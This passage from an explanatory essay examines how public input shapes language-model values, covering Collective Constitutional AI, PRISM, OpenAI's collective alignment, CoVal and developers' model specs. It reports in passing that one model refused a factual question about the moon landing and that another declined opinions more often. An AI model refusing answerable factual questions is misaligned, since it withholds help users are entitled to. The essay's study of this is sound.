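Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 95% of A and 70% of B agree with has 87% support overall and a score of 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. The team chose this cut-off to give the new constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own had.

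*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a large group from being outvoted by a larger one, but with only two groups it does little for small minorities. If everyone agrees with a statement except a minority that makes up 5% of one group, the score is still 0.95.

How people's judgments are combined can matter as much as whose judgments they are. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining ratings:

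overall score = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

In this formula, u is one person's rating, and a higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied people. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ratings and takes a root, and for very large α only the lowest rating counts. Suppose ten people rate two answers out of 10. Six rate a one-sided answer 10 and four rate it 2, while all ten rate a balanced answer 6. The one-sided answer has the higher ordinary average (6.8 to 6), but the balanced answer has the higher geometric mean (6 to 5.3). The same ratings could produce a partisan assistant or a balanced one, depending on the formula.

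### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model with the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test. It was also more likely to answer contentious questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

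On OpinionQA, the model with the public's constitution matched the opinions of every American political group less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The effect is small and comes from a single pair of models, but it shows that following principles chosen by the public can move a model's answers further from the public's own opinions.

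Participants agreed on most statements, but many statements were abstract. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be unbiased and still disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is biased. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Both models also learned to be helpful from the same human ratings, which the public's constitution did not replace.

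### PRISM and Community Alignment

Other projects ask people to judge actual answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) presents ratings by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) living in 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the dataset to study personalised models, the British and American samples had 300 people each and matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. That leaves 900 people for the other countries, an average of at most about 12 per country, which is far too few to represent a national public.

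Each participant first filled in a survey and described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. They then wrote an opening message, rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Unlike ordinary collections of ratings that are averaged together, this one links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can see whose preferences a model is learning and weight them differently, or train a model for one person or group.

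Participants chose what to write about, which brought back some self-selection. Even if the whole sample was representative, if only people with strong views on abortion raised the subject, only they rated the answers about it. Pokhriyal and colleagues used the term "participation bias" for the same problem on Twitter.

The answers people are shown also limit the preferences they can express. If all four answers to a question about immigration lean the same way, a rater who leans the other way can only choose the least bad one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, shows that existing methods of collecting preferences miss some of them. A better sample of people would not solve this if the answers they rate are too similar. The dataset is meant to help models represent more varied preferences, but the paper doesn't recommend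 that models adopt every preference they can represent.

Both projects produced datasets, and their effect on a model's stance depends on which ratings a developer uses and how the developer combines them.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge model answers, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third were in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

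Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. Three reflected different opinions about the best way to respond, which partly avoids the problem of answers that are too similar. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time on average.

That figure is a poor measure of agreement on politics, because the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Agreement on these subjects can be much lower than the average. The participants also never read the Model Spec, so the figure measures their agreement with a model's interpretation of it.

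OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to its written rules and adopted some of those changes after an internal review, so the project's immediate effect was on the rules rather than on a model. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they wanted, and it says it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the same participants had written and rated. When the request was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some participants wanted thorough arguments on both sides, while others wanted the model to take a clear position. On average, participants rated the first criterion positively and the second negatively. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. For this question,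 it includes the criterion asking for arguments on both sides but not the one asking for a clear position. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

On average, only 17 people rated the criteria for each request. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points when opinion is evenly split, so which view is dominant could easily depend on who happened to see the request.

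In a follow-up with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The group's combined ranking put that answer higher about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predict a group's overall preference better than an individual member's.

### Which parts of self-selection came back

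These projects limit each person's influence, which fixes one of the main problems with forums. In OpenAI's study, for example, nobody could review more than 20 requests.

But all three samples below still favoured some people over others:

| Project | People | Who was excluded or less likely to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | People unfamiliar with generative AI |
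| PRISM | 1,500 in 75 countries | People who don't speak English or do paid tasks online |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 in 19 countries | People who can't read English |

The British survey of chatbot opinion showed that matching a sample to the census doesn't remove these differences. People who have never discussed AI may want a more cautious assistant than people of the same age and income who use one every day.

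A developer could reduce the problem by asking a randomly recruited panel, such as Pew's, to judge the same statements or answers. Panel members unfamiliar with AI might need an explanation of it first, which Huang and colleagues recommend for communities that have had little contact with it. Using such a panel would cost more than using crowdworkers, but these projects needed only 1,000 to 1,500 people each.

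### Should a model's opinions match the public's?

One argument for matching the public is that if a model has to lean one way or another, the public has a more legitimate claim to choose the direction than a few developers and paid raters do. OpenAI and "Collective Constitutional AI" both say that developers should not decide alone how models behave.

A slant that would hardly matter in one forum member could matter a great deal in a popular assistant, because the assistant reaches far more people. A thousand human advisers will have a variety of opinions, so their clients as a group hear a mixture. If one model replaces all the advisers, every client may hear the same slant. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which opinionated advice from models influenced people's judgments.

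Neither reach nor legitimacy is enough to justify matching a model's opinions to the public's. A model that reaches many people should avoid one-sided answers, and giving everyone both sides does that better than giving 60% of users one side and 40% the other. Legitimacy is a reason to let the public choose the rules, but the public may not choose a model that shares its opinions. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI favoured impartiality, as did the people who rated the criteria for the basic income question. Neither group was a random sample, and nobody asked them directly whether a model should mirror public opinion, but their answers give little support to the idea that it should.

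The most obvious objection is that many people can be wrong about facts. If a model's answers matched those of the young adults in Pew's survey, 3 of every 100 people who asked about the Holocaust would read that it was a myth, compared with 20 if the answers matched the opt-in poll.

Supporters of matching can reply that it should apply only to questions without a correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest limiting a distributional model to reasonable answers. That deals with Holocaust denial, but many political questions combine facts and values. Whether a basic income would help the economy depends partly on how people respond to it, which researchers can study, and partly on what counts as help.

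Reflecting people's opinions can also conflict with protecting rights. If 60% of people wanted to bar a minority from certain jobs, most people who believe in equal rights would not want an assistant to recommend it 60% of the time. In CoVal, participants considered a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. They gave high ratings to criteria that included challenging the stereotype and warning about the law. The crowd supported equal treatment in this case, but rights that depend on its ratings would not protect people when the crowd opposes equal treatment.

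The usual reply is to exempt rights from the vote, as many democratic constitutions do. OpenAI's resistance to changing its higher-level rules has a similar effect. But at present the company decides which rules are exempt, which weakens the claim that public input makes the rules legitimate.

A developer also has to choose which public a model should match. Suppose 80% of people support a policy in a country of 300 million, and 20% support it in a country of 1.4 billion. Support across both countries is about 31%, so a model that matched the combined figure would be 49 points off in the first country and 11 in the second. If the developer matched each country separately, a woman asking about her right to work would get different answers depending on where she lived, and dissidents would get the majority opinion they disagree with.

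Finally, people's first answers may not be the best standard, because they might change their minds after hearing the evidence and talking to people who disagree. OpenAI's participants judged each answer by itself, without weighing one principle against another, and both OpenAI and Huang and colleagues suggest more deliberation in future. But deliberation takes time, and people who will spend a weekend discussing AI are probably less typical of the public than people who will answer a ten-minute survey. Organisers may therefore get better-informed opinions from a less representative sample. Random invitations and payment can reduce this problem but not remove it.

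For an assistant, presenting the reasonable positions avoids more of these objections than matching the public does, but it can make two positions look equally well supported when they aren't. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has, although they note that language models struggle with this. In the first example, the model would give the case for each side and add that 60% of the public supports the policy. That figure would have to come from a good survey, because estimating it from forum posts would reintroduce the skew.

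### Developers' rules and the US government's order

OpenAI's rules are closest to Overton and steerable pluralism. The February 2025 Model Spec already instructed models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the document around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

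*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the new version, a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. If the user doesn't say which side to take, this is not steerable pluralism, because the model has to choose for itself, and any slant from its training text or raters can affect the choice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

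Under the new Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should also support a user's reflection without treating its own prediction of the outcome as the user's decision. This fits the case for presenting several views, and it counts against having a model predict what the public would conclude after deliberation and give that as the answer.

Anthropic aims for what it calls even-handedness. Its test of paired requests mainly measures steerable pluralism, although the credit it gives for acknowledging opposing views is closer to Overton pluralism. The test does not take into account how many people hold each view. Mowshowitz, comparing the two companies' methods more broadly, describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as centred on character and virtue.

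In July 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order that bars "woke" AI from federal contracts and requires "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to the news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*. The article points out that the government is the technology industry's biggest customer, so the order puts pressure on companies to show that their models are neutral.

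Neither demand is the same as matching public opinion. A truth-seeking model has to contradict the majority when the majority is wrong. Neutrality is harder to define, since a model could satisfy it by presenting both sides, helping either side on request or declining to give an opinion. These behaviours would score differently on the same test. On OpinionQA, for example, the model with the public's constitution lost points, apparently because it declined to answer more often, but an official looking for neutrality might count those refusals in its favour.
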